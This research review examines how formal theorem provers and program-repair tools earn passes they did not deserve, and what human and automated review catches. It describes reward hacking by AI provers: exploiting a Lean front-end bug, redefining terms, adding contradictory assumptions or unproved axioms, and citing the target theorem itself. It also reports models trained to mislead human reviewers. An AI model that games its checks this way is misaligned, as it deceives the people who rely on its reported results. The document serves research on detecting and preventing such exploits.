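An accepted proof of an open conjecture is a reason to suspect the formal statement. Google DeepMind regularly runs its prover AlphaProof on the Formal Conjectures collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and people who inspect the results mainly find misformalizations. This is the same selection effect that Stroebl and colleagues found in programming. Genuine open problems are nearly always out of the prover's reach, but faulty versions may be easy, so they make up most of what it solves.

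The contributors use these runs to find errors. One draft concerned very large infinite graphs and the number of colours that their smaller subgraphs need. AlphaProof found a trivial answer, which helped uncover a discrepancy between two papers from the 1960s. The first required "at most" a certain infinite number of colours, and the second omitted "at most". Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention similar discoveries from Alexeev's work with Aristotle, including a condition on m that should have been on n.

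As provers improve, they also solve more of the real problems. AlphaProof Nexus, a newer Google DeepMind system, tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. *Formal Conjectures* describes these as nine Erdős problems, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts seven, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. One of the other three depends on what Erdős meant by "density"; the system disproved it under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. For another problem, the system settled two of three parts, and for the last, it settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed. None of these results is a trick, but "nine problems solved" would mislead a reader about how many problems the system unambiguously resolved.

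Adamczewski and Bloom then built a benchmark that tests the strength view more directly. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Formal Conjectures. A language-model pipeline produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Where Erdős's wording could be read as more than one question, Bloom picked the reading that best captured its spirit. Five AI models each made one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300. Either a proof or a disproof counted as a solution.

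OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four models resolved none. Astra resolved five with repeated attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. In the summaries, Bloom treats all five as answers to the questions Erdős asked. Astra tried 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures two to five times each and resolved none of them.

Astra apparently found no loopholes in the 68 statements. If stronger provers mainly found more loopholes, one able to settle famous open problems should have found some. This favours the review view, at least where the reviewer is as well informed as Bloom. The failed attempts are also evidence, because Astra would almost certainly have easily solved any problem whose statement contained a contradiction as simple as the one about zero periods. However, five resolutions are a small sample, and mathematicians have not yet studied the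 proofs in detail.

The audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* suggests a more general reason why the unintended share can fall. Three of the 14 unfaithful statements were weaker than intended, and a stronger prover can add to its total only by proving more of the others once it has proved those three. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved about 22 of the 100 in a single pass without tools, while Claude Opus 5 proved 68 with access to Lean. Even if each model proved all three weakened statements, these would make up 14% of Gemini's proofs and 4% of Claude's. The statements all have known proofs or are simple checks, so the pattern may not hold for open conjectures, where genuine solutions are rare.

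Correcting a statement does not guarantee that a prover can prove it. The system that solved Problem 728 quickly proved the corrected statement. But the two provers that Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested still failed on 17 and 18 of the 20 corrected statements, and Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 did not address the harder version.

The solver should also not write the formal statement. Reviewers had to check the 218 new definitions behind OpenAI's August 2026 results. For its later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only technical details such as notation. People had written and reviewed that statement before the proof existed, so they could not have fitted it to the proof.

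Pre-written statements can still be wrong in ways that early attempts do not reveal. Half of the unfaithful statements in the audit were at least as hard as the originals. When a weak prover fails on such a statement, it looks like an ordinary hard problem. Only a strong prover can find a proof, and it would then have proved the wrong theorem. Because the proof would come from a long search, there would be no suspicious shortcut to prompt anyone to reread the statement.

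## Theorem proving when the checking procedure has gaps

A prover can also get credit for a theorem it has not proved. Lean's kernel is small and rarely wrong, but an evaluation relies on several other programs, and a flaw in any of them can turn a failed attempt into a pass. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) says that proof assistants provide training rewards "without reward hacking issues". That is nearly true of the kernel, but at least two teams have trained provers against checks that accepted fake proofs.

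### What a passed check depends on

The trusted base is all the software and assumptions that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable. A prover submits a text file, and Lean's front end runs the commands in it to build a formal proof with every step spelled out. The kernel checks that proof against the statement. Then a script written by whoever runs the evaluation determines from Lean's messages whether the file proves the target theorem.

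Lean normally prints a warning when a proof skips a step with `sorry`, and evaluation scripts check for that warning or for the word itself. If Lean's front end fails to issue the warning, an unfinished proof can look finished.

Axioms are a second weak point. Lean has a few standard axioms, but a file can declare more. The `sorry` keyword also relies on a special axiom that can prove any statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that a benchmark statement ending in `sorry` enters Lean's environment as an accepted fact, so a prover may be able to complete the proof by citing the theorem itself. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which records a statement without letting anyone cite it.

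Lean can settle some statements by calculation. Its kernel can do the calculation, which is slow, or Lean can run it as compiled code and accept the answer. The faster method adds the whole compiler to the trusted base, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known bugs in compiled evaluation have produced proofs of false statements.

Finally, the script has to confirm that the file proves the intended theorem. Comparing the wording is not enough, because a file can keep a theorem's wording but change the definition of a term in it. The kernel then correctly verifies a different theorem. The effect is the same as a misformalization, except that the prover introduces the error after people have reviewed the statement.

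### A bug that looked like a skill

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two language models of the same name, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

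The small model did surprisingly well when it wrote proofs directly, without reasoning at length first. It solved 23 of the 658 problems this way, and the large model solved 16. Reasoning first raised the large model's total to 49 but cut the small model's to 11, although it helped the small model on every other benchmark in the report. The small model also solved 13 problems that the large one never did.

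Ren and colleagues found that the small model often restated problems about finite quantities in terms of cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. They presented the technique as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

One of the printed proofs suggests otherwise. The problem concerns an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. The prover must show that if the grid contains an a × b block of 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof restates this inequality with cardinal numbers, then calls a command that searches Lean's library for a result that fits. This leaves out the whole argument, because the proof never uses the fact that the rows are perpendicular. Without that condition the theorem is false, since a grid filled entirely with 1s is a counterexample.

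Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a front-end bug that let this command report success without a complete proof passing the kernel's ordinary check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug. One was on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and two were PutnamBench proofs by the 7-billion-parameter model. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) credits the DeepSeek team with reporting the bug, so the team seems to have revised its account.

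This complicates the case for relying on review. An expert team inspected the outputs because the score was unexpected, and they found the relevant pattern but at first mistook it for real mathematics.

### Did the larger model do the same?

The larger model probably did not exploit the bug to any great extent. Ren and colleagues describe the cardinal-number technique as "noticeably absent" from its outputs, but they based this on reading the outputs and could have missed a different use of the same bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues do not clearly say which model produced the miniF2F proof. A 2026 comparison by another team gives the larger model's score as 7.1%, which corresponds to 47 of 658 problems, not 49. The team does not explain the difference, which may have nothing to do with the bug.

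On this evidence, the smaller model exploited the checker more, which counts against a simple link between capability and exploitation. Chance may have played a large part. Each round of reinforcement learning sampled 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 problems, or 8,192 proofs. An exploit that turned up once in 10,000 attempts would have had a 56% chance of appearing in any one round. The training method rewarded each proof relative to the others for the same problem, so if a model could not find a valid proof, a lone exploit among its 32 attempts would have received all the reinforcement. A model that happened to find the bug early could soon be using it regularly, while a stronger model that never found it would not learn to exploit it.

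### A sudden jump in the pass rate

The clearest evidence on the effect of training steps comes from *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter prover trained at the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of the model's proofs that passed the checks rose sharply. The team found that the model was exploiting the evaluation software.

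The checks, taken from existing open-source software, required only that the file compile and that the target theorem keep its original wording. The model could change everything around the theorem. Honest proofs often need this freedom to add definitions and intermediate results, but it also let the model change what the theorem meant.

The LongCat team catalogued nine kinds of exploit. Some changed the problem by replacing the theorem with a trivial one, redefining terms it used or adding a contradictory assumption. Others introduced unproved axioms or switched off Lean's safeguards against circular reasoning. The rest changed how Lean read the file or made it stop reading before the part that needed a proof.

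The team then wrote a stricter check, which parses the file and compares its structure with the original problem. They added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80. To compare the results, they took one model from each version of the training and had it write proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Proofs that passed | Step 100, original reward | Step 96, repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
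| Lean compiles the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem also keeps its wording | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

If the stricter check is right, 71% of the proofs that passed the old checks under the original reward were unintended (713 of 999), compared with 29% under the repaired reward (203 of 702). The model trained on the original reward also produced 213 fewer valid proofs, despite four more steps of training. It may have lost some skill or used exploits on problems it could have solved with valid proofs.

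Both models were trained further from the step-80 model, and they differ mainly in the reward they received afterwards. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the extra exploitation, although each reward had only one run. It does not show how the unintended share changed from step to step, because the team did not publish the same figures for step 80. The repaired reward reduced the share if it was already above 29% by then, but if it was lower, exploitation kept growing for a while even under the repaired reward.

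The jump in the pass rate partly fills this gap. It happened during a single run with fixed checks, and the pass rate no longer surged after the repair. More training against a flawed checker therefore led to an abrupt increase in exploitation. The shares are less certain, because the stricter check may reject some harmless additions or miss a tenth kind of exploit.

The team noticed the problem because the jump was so large. A smaller gain might have passed for ordinary progress, as it might have with Sakana's GPU kernels.

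### Tree search and hidden axioms

Vamshi and Yang kept their models fixed and changed how they searched. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary English. In each of four rounds, a model proposes four next steps, scores them and writes several complete Lean proofs for each. The search then favours branches with high scores and many proofs that compile. A fake proof that compiles raises the value of its branch just as a real one does, so this kind of search could in principle favour exploits.

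To find the fake proofs, they had Lean list the axioms that each accepted proof used and rejected any proof that relied on the axiom behind `sorry`. They ran Lean 4.15.0, which still had the front-end bug. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems.

| Search method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | Rejected by the audit | Unintended share |
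|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| Independent sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 43% |

Tree search returned more than twice as many fake proofs as independent sampling, but it also returned more real ones. At 128 attempts, the share of fakes was almost the same for both methods. At 32 attempts it was higher for tree search, but independent sampling found only 13 solutions, so the difference could easily be chance. These figures support Vamshi and Yang's caution in not attributing the fakes to the search method.

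With independent sampling, going from 32 to 128 attempts raised the number of proofs that survived the audit only from 9 to 10, while fake proofs doubled from 4 to 8. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern with short programs, where later solutions were more often wrong. With tree search, the same increase added 9 real proofs and 8 fake ones.

The choice of model mattered much more than the search method. The audit found no fake proofs from two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, on any benchmark or with either method. Both had access to the same bug, and their developers had also used reinforcement learning with feedback from Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward", which seems too strong.

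The audit also changed which prover scored higher. With tree search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek model appeared to solve 44 problems to Goedel's 36. After the audit, DeepSeek had 25 and Goedel still had 36. A developer who chose between them on unaudited scores would have picked the weaker prover, because its score included proofs that exploited gaps in the checker.

None of the DeepSeek model's fake proofs succeeded on two sets of physics problems. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know enough formal physics to set up the exploit. If so, some exploits need a certain level of skill in the subject, and a better prover could use them more widely. A simpler explanation is that physics problems rarely involve the sizes of finite sets, so the cardinal-number technique had little use.

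### Repairing the checks

The easiest repair is to list the axioms a proof uses, which takes one extra command and a second compilation. The list can reveal missing steps, added axioms and reliance on compiled evaluation. It doesn't catch a proof that redefines a term in the theorem, because the altered theorem may need no unusual axioms.

The Lean community's comparator covers more of the trusted base. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the target, permits only a conservative set of axioms, and rejects compiled evaluation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that comparator does not address the front-end bug behind the DeepSeek proofs. That seems too pessimistic, because comparator checks axioms, and Vamshi and Yang's axiom audit exposed proofs that relied on this bug.

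Strict rules also reject some honest work. A sample proof outline printed by the LongCat team uses compiled evaluation to establish that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. The result is correct, but comparator would reject the proof until someone replaced that step. Replacing it would be easy here because the kernel can do this small calculation itself, but it would be harder for a theorem that depends on a very long computation.

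Independent kernels protect against a flaw in the main kernel. Several exist, including nanoda, written in Rust, and Lean4Lean, written in Lean. Each rechecks the finished formal proof, so a false theorem has to get past two separately written programs. Rechecking the finished proof also avoids relying on the front end's messages. But a second kernel would also accept a redefined theorem, since the proof of it is valid. None of the exploits described above required a flaw in the kernel. Provers had easier gaps to use, so their failure to break the kernel is weak evidence of how well it would withstand them once those gaps are closed.

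A language model is a poor substitute for these checks. Ulusan and colleagues paired 250 correct proofs with incorrect ones and asked models to pick the correct proof, showing each pair in both orders. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right in both orders for 59.8% of pairs. The best specialized prover was right for 24.4%, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

Developers need the strict checks during training as well as in the final evaluation. An audit at step 100 of the LongCat run would have removed the 713 suspect proofs, but the model would still have produced only 286 valid ones.

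Fixes can also take a long time to reach researchers. Lean's developers fixed the front-end bug in version 4.20.0, but researchers often stay on an older version so that their benchmarks still compile and their scores remain comparable. Vamshi and Yang were using an affected version in 2026. The LongCat team also ran its checks on Lean 4.15, and its list of nine exploits does not include this bug.

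## What review and automated checks catch, and what they cost

Review can take little effort in formal settings because specifications are usually much shorter than whatever meets them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a verified version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. The program has about 1,000 lines, and the proof of one safety property has about 30,000, which a reviewer who trusts the proof checker doesn't need to read.

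One fix to a specification can prevent many failures. For example, adding a few tests stopped GenProg from returning wrong patches. Some unintended solutions, such as a sorter that returns an empty list, are so absurd that anyone who looks at them will reject them.

### Reading the solution or reading the specification

A reviewer can read every solution, or read the specification once and leave the solutions to the checker. Reading a solution is enough if the reviewer can tell whether it does what the user wants, even when the tests are poor. But it gives no assurance about the next solution. Reading the specification covers everything the checker will accept, including solutions too long to read. It is enough only if the checker is sound and the specification excludes every unintended solution.

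Program repair mostly needs someone to review the patches, because a few hundred tests cannot exclude every wrong patch, however carefully someone reads the tests. Theorem proving mostly needs someone to review the formal statement. Once a reviewer is satisfied that a Lean statement matches the conjecture, a strange proof establishes the conjecture as well as an elegant one. Verified software needs more review than either, because a theorem about a program usually relies on assumptions about the network and the operating system, which someone also has to check.

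The work of reading solutions grows with their number. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) mentions a single experiment by another group that produced more than 66,000 patches that passed their tests.

### The price of reading patches

Long and Rinard calculated how much a developer using their repair tools would have to read. They assumed the developer reads up to ten patches for each fault, in the order the tool found them, and stops at the first correct one. The table covers the 24 faults for which at least one search space contained a correct patch.

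| Tool and search space | Other faults: patches read | Other faults: correct fixes | php faults: patches read | php faults: correct fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, baseline | 45 | 5 | 39 | 11 |
| Prophet, largest | 64 | 3 | 27 | 5 |
| SPR, baseline | 59 | 4 | 39 | 10 |
| SPR, largest | 72 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Prophet's baseline patches in random order | 76 | 2.1 | 49 | 10.4 |

Enlarging Prophet's search space raised the number of patches a developer had to read per correct fix from 9 to 21 outside php, but only from 3.5 to 5.4 on php, which has much stronger tests. SPR's figure for php in the largest space looks low because SPR often timed out and left the developer few patches to read.

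In the baseline space, Prophet produced first patches for 22 faults, and 15 of those patches were correct. Reading the other 62 patches yielded only one more fix. A sensible developer would read only the first patch and, if it was wrong, fix the fault by hand.

Even these estimates are optimistic. They assume a developer who never misjudges a patch, and they leave out the 45 faults for which no search space contained a correct patch. At ten patches each, those faults could add up to 450 incorrect patches to read.

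### How well people judge patches

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, asked 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight repair tools. Five developers compared each patch with the project's own fix and said whether the two were equivalent. All five agreed on 118 patches, and a majority agreed on 187, judging 152 wrong and 35 correct.

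Each developer had agreed to spend up to an hour, so a judgement took at most about two minutes on average. That is quick, but they had the right answer in front of them, which a maintainer facing a new bug would not have. Even at that speed, reading each of the 66,000 patches once would take about 2,500 hours.

The researchers who built the tools had already published their own labels for these patches, and 89% of those labels matched the majority's verdict. Of the 152 patches that the majority considered wrong, the researchers had labeled 10 as correct, a miss rate of 7%. But they had labeled only 43 patches as correct in total, so 23% of the patches they approved were wrong. This share is much higher than the miss rate because wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by more than four to one.

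Some errors were probably lapses of attention. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority and asked them to look again, without saying why. Eight replied, and five of those changed their answer.

A majority of reviewers can also misjudge a patch. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a fault in a charting library. The first tool's developers called it correct, the second's called it wrong, and the third's were unsure. The independent developers in the 2018 study considered it wrong. When Ye and colleagues raised the case with the second and third teams, both concluded that the patch was correct.

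Ye and colleagues also re-examined 257 patches that researchers had published as correct. Of these, 160 were identical to the human fix apart from formatting and comments. The researchers had analysed the other 97 and judged them equivalent to the human fix, but 10 were wrong, all confirmed by the original researchers. In one, the tool had added the right statement one line too early, a mistake that a reader is unlikely to notice in the source code but that made the program run out of memory on some inputs.

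The ten errors came from 6 of the 14 tools in the study. Four of the errors involved patches from a 2016 paper, so those labels had gone uncorrected for two or three years.

These reviewers all compared patches against known fixes. There is less evidence about developers who rely on wrong patches in their own work, though Le-Cong and colleagues cite research suggesting that low-quality patches can make developers perform worse.

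### Generated tests and reference fixes

Ye and colleagues found the ten mislabelled patches automatically. They ran two test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, on the human-fixed program and recorded its behaviour on many inputs. A patch failed if the patched program behaved differently on any of those inputs. The table compares this method with two others that also use the human fix.

| Check | Wrong patches missed | Correct patches rejected |
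|---|---|---|
| DiffTGen and Randoop (Le and colleagues) | 66% (101 of 152) | None of 35 |
| EvoSuite and Randoop (Ye and colleagues) | 28% (107 of 381) | 2.3% (6 of 257) |
| Invalidator (Le-Cong and colleagues) | 21% of 508 | About 3% of 377 |

DiffTGen, an earlier tool, compares only the values the two programs compute. Ye and colleagues also counted crashes and unexpected error messages as differences. They found EvoSuite much better than Randoop at exposing wrong patches. Invalidator looks for properties that hold in the program both before and after the human fix, such as a counter that always increases, and rejects patches that break them. If this check is inconclusive, it uses a trained classifier.

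The 2.3% false-alarm rate looks better than it should because it includes correct patches identical to the human fix, which cannot behave differently from it. Among the 87 correct patches that differed from the human fix, the tests rejected 6, or 7%. Two of these false alarms came from flaws in the human fix, and another came from a test that used a negative error tolerance, which makes no sense.

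Generating and running the new tests took a modest amount of computing time, about 280 machine-hours for 638 patches, or 26 minutes per patch. Most of that went to test generation. Reusing tests from an earlier study required no generation time and still caught 57% of the wrong patches.

The bigger limitation is that these methods need an existing fix for the bug, so researchers can use them to grade repair tools but maintainers can't use them on open bugs. Ye and colleagues mention one method, PATCH-SIM, that compares how the programs behave during tests and needs no reference fix. It wrongly rejects about 8% of human-written patches.

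How much any such check helps also depends on what share of the incoming patches are wrong. Suppose it misses 28% of wrong patches and rejects 7% of correct ones. If 90% of the incoming patches are wrong, as with GenProg, then 73% of those that pass the check are still wrong. If 11% are wrong, the lower estimate for recent coding agents, only 4% of those that pass are wrong. The review view is therefore much more plausible for a search that already produces mostly correct patches.

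### Vacuity checks

Other automated checks examine the specification instead of the solution. Hardware engineers often use model checking, which tests whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a formula. The formula "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is vacuously true of a design that never sends a request.

Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

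It seems too strong to say that a vacuous pass always indicates a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers in other studies did not consider every vacuous pass a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also take a lot of computation to check, so a user can wait a long time for results of no interest.

Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the documentation for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, describes a simple check that tries to prove each rule a second time. For the second attempt, the tool removes the rule's assertions and puts the single assertion "false" at the end. If the tool can prove that, no input satisfies the rule's assumptions, and the original proof shows nothing about the program. This check would catch the contradictory Lean statements described earlier and would take one more proof attempt.

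A vacuity check would not catch the empty-list sorter, whose specification is consistent but too weak. Certora's *Checking Specifications* warns that such a check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, and suggests mutation testing instead. Mutation testing alters the program and checks whether the specification rejects the altered versions. If one of them returned an empty list and still passed, the missing clause would be obvious.

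### Screening Lean statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models for two jobs in their audit of Lean benchmarks. The first was to discard false warnings from their automatic checks, such as a warning about division by zero when the surrounding code already excludes zero. On a set of 55 hand-labelled warnings, the best model was right 83% of the time and cost 9 cents. It kept 86% of the warnings about real problems and discarded the rest, about one in seven.

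The second job was to find Lean statements with the wrong meaning. For each question, GPT-5.2 received an informal problem, its Lean version and a description of one type of error, and had to say whether that error was present. Checking 92 problems for six types of error took 552 questions and cost $6.86 in total. The model found 91% of the real errors (its recall), but only 24% of the errors it reported were real (its precision).

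Together with the model's overall accuracy of 55%, these rates imply that the set contained about 84 real errors. The model found all but about eight of them and raised roughly 240 false alarms. It answered "yes" to more than half of the questions.

At that price, screening all 7,559 statements in the Formal Conjectures collection would cost about $560. The larger expense would be paying experts to read what the model flags. A smaller share of those flags would be correct than on the test set, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues assembled largely from known errors. If the correct answer were "yes" for only 2% of the questions and the model erred at the same rates as on the test set, about 3% of its reports would be right, so an expert would have to read around 30 to find one real error.

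The model did best on wrong definitions and missing conditions, where the mismatch is often plain from the text. It did much worse on mistranslations, where help would be most useful because the reviewer has to work out what the Lean code means.

Human correction also leaves faults behind. One widely used version of the miniF2F benchmark had 13 certified faults in November 2023 and still has 6. A later release followed a detailed human audit, yet Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 8 certified faults in each of its two versions. Harmonic's version had none. The audit missed errors that automated checks could find. The two methods evidently miss different things, which is a good reason to use both.

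### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for errors that had survived a complete proof. Reading code and running tests revealed 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave users wrong results.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in formally verified distributed systems, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the "shim layer", a thin piece of unverified code that connects the verified program to the outside world. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes them as saying they spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs.

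MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists the ways a verified system can still have bugs. The developers may have made a wrong assumption about the operating system or another unverified part. Nobody proves the specification itself, so it may also guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether the system can carry out the same request twice.

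The eight fruitless months are strong evidence that proofs work where they apply. But experts wrote these specifications with great care and still left gaps, which another team found only by examining them closely. The programmers were trying to make their programs work, and no search procedure was trying to exploit the gaps, so the 16 bugs show what careful authors overlook. A strong optimizer could find gaps that ordinary use and testing would never reveal.

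### Estimating what nobody caught

The record leaves out unintended solutions that nobody noticed, which can make review look better than it is. Two different checks on the same solutions allow a rough estimate of how many escaped. Ecologists use the same method to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one check catches a wrong patches, another catches b, and m patches are in both groups. If the checks are independent, the second should catch the same fraction of all N wrong patches as it does of those the first one caught. Then m/a = b/N, so

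N = ab/m.

We can test this formula on the patch studies because people also labelled every patch. In the 2018 study, DiffTGen caught 27 wrong patches and Randoop caught 31, with 7 in common. The formula gives an estimate of about 120 wrong patches, but the developers had found 152. In the 2019 study, EvoSuite caught 248 of the patches that researchers had labelled wrong and Randoop caught 118, with 92 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 318, but the researchers had labelled 381 as wrong.

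Both estimates are about a fifth too low, probably because a patch that is easy for one check to catch tends to be easy for the other. They are still closer to the truth than the numbers the checks caught, 51 and 274. A team that reviews specifications could make the same kind of estimate by having two reviewers work separately and then compare their lists, and should treat the result as a minimum.

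The formula cannot account for errors that both checks are bound to miss, because such errors change none of the three numbers. Two language models with similar training could easily overlook the same errors. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the formula would indicate that they had found nearly every error.

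## Whether less readable solutions make review more expensive

Most reviewers in the patch studies judged short edits with the correct fix beside them. Their speed and accuracy may be a poor guide to how people cope with long or strange solutions. If stronger search returns solutions that are harder to read, review could get worse even where the unintended share stays the same. The argument has three steps:

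1. A checker treats a readable solution and an unreadable one alike, so optimizing for a pass puts no value on readability.
2. As search gets stronger, it therefore returns longer and stranger solutions.
3. Each review then takes longer or misses more errors.

Nearly every checker described so far ignores readability, but that alone does not steer a search away from readable solutions. A language model starts out imitating human writing, so something else has to push it away from readable solutions, such as a reward that longer answers earn more often. Some pressures make solutions easier to review. Massalin's superoptimizer selected the shortest program, and although its programs were odd, they were short enough to check by hand.

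### Training for correct answers alone

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

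Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were reliable on solutions the model wrote before training, but slower and less accurate on those it wrote afterwards. The decline was largest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where review matters most.

This supports the second and third steps of the argument, with strength measured in training steps. Reviewers might recover some of the lost accuracy if they had more time, but the argument predicts that they would need more time. A bigger caveat is that the grader checked only the final answer, so the working could get worse without affecting the grade. A proof kernel checks every step, and a test suite runs the program itself. Both still allow padding and needless detours, but much less nonsense.

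### Wrong programs that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models using stand-ins for human approval as rewards, then measured how often people accepted wrong answers. They found that people checking code wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests for each programming problem. For questions about long passages, they used reward models trained on human judgements.

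Reviewers had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. The table covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
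| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The people checking programs spent only 3% longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds instead of 540), so nearly all of the harm came from errors they missed. At the rates they missed them, about 60% more wrong programs would pass review even if the search produced no more of them.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Reviewers struggled to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which these programs often passed. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Since the programs became both less readable and better at passing simple tests, the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes on review.

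When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so much of the harm came from the weak specification rather than from optimization itself. Both experiments date from 2024 and used older models and hurried reviewers, including ten students in the programming task. They show that the effect can occur, but are a poor guide to its size today.

### Checking machine-written mathematics

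Mathematicians who check proofs for a living have more time and expertise than those reviewers. In spring 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, used GPT-5.4 Pro to prove a conjecture of Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, the mathematician Jared Lichtman calls the raw proof "actually quite poor" and says that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao then shortened it. The central idea was a formula already well known in related areas, so the proof was hard to follow mostly because of how it was written.

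In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The same day, Alon, Bloom and seven co-authors (2026) published *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, which contains what they call a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the proof. Their version is also somewhat simpler and more general than the original. In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on research funding, Park (2026) uses the episode to argue that a machine's proof becomes useful knowledge only once experts have reworked it.

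The reworking took nine mathematicians, one of them a Fields medallist, and few results will attract that much attention. But in both cases the experts produced a proof that other people could read. This counts against the strongest form of the second step, in which powerful search finds solutions that nobody can state simply.

A long search can also produce a short solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes two multi-agent systems that Liu helped develop. Danus, mainly using GPT-5.5, proved 3,157 intermediate facts on a problem about matroids, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. Pharos, a later system using GPT-6 Astra, proved 273 facts on a problem in algebraic geometry and used four. The problems differ, so the two cases don't show a trend, but in both a reviewer could ignore most of what the search produced.

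What remains can still be hard to read. Liu says experts cannot read Danus's papers quickly, partly because the papers compress too many steps and use unconventional notation. Pharos gave two mathematicians a manuscript within an hour. They asked it to improve the bounds, then spent several days cleaning up the proof with another model's help.

The number of papers is a separate problem from their readability. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presents its model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts eventually judged about five of the ten correct. Eight months later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, about half of them unverified. Liu, citing the news site Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

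Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure depends on how many of the others anyone had read closely. OSVerify, an AI reviewer that Liu helped to build, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision. The eleven were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for the release. A referee would struggle to review 722 papers even if they were clearly written, so the release is better evidence about how volume affects review than about how legibility does.

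### Review when output triples

The best evidence from software is also mainly about volume. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company handled the extra load mostly with automated review.

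| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

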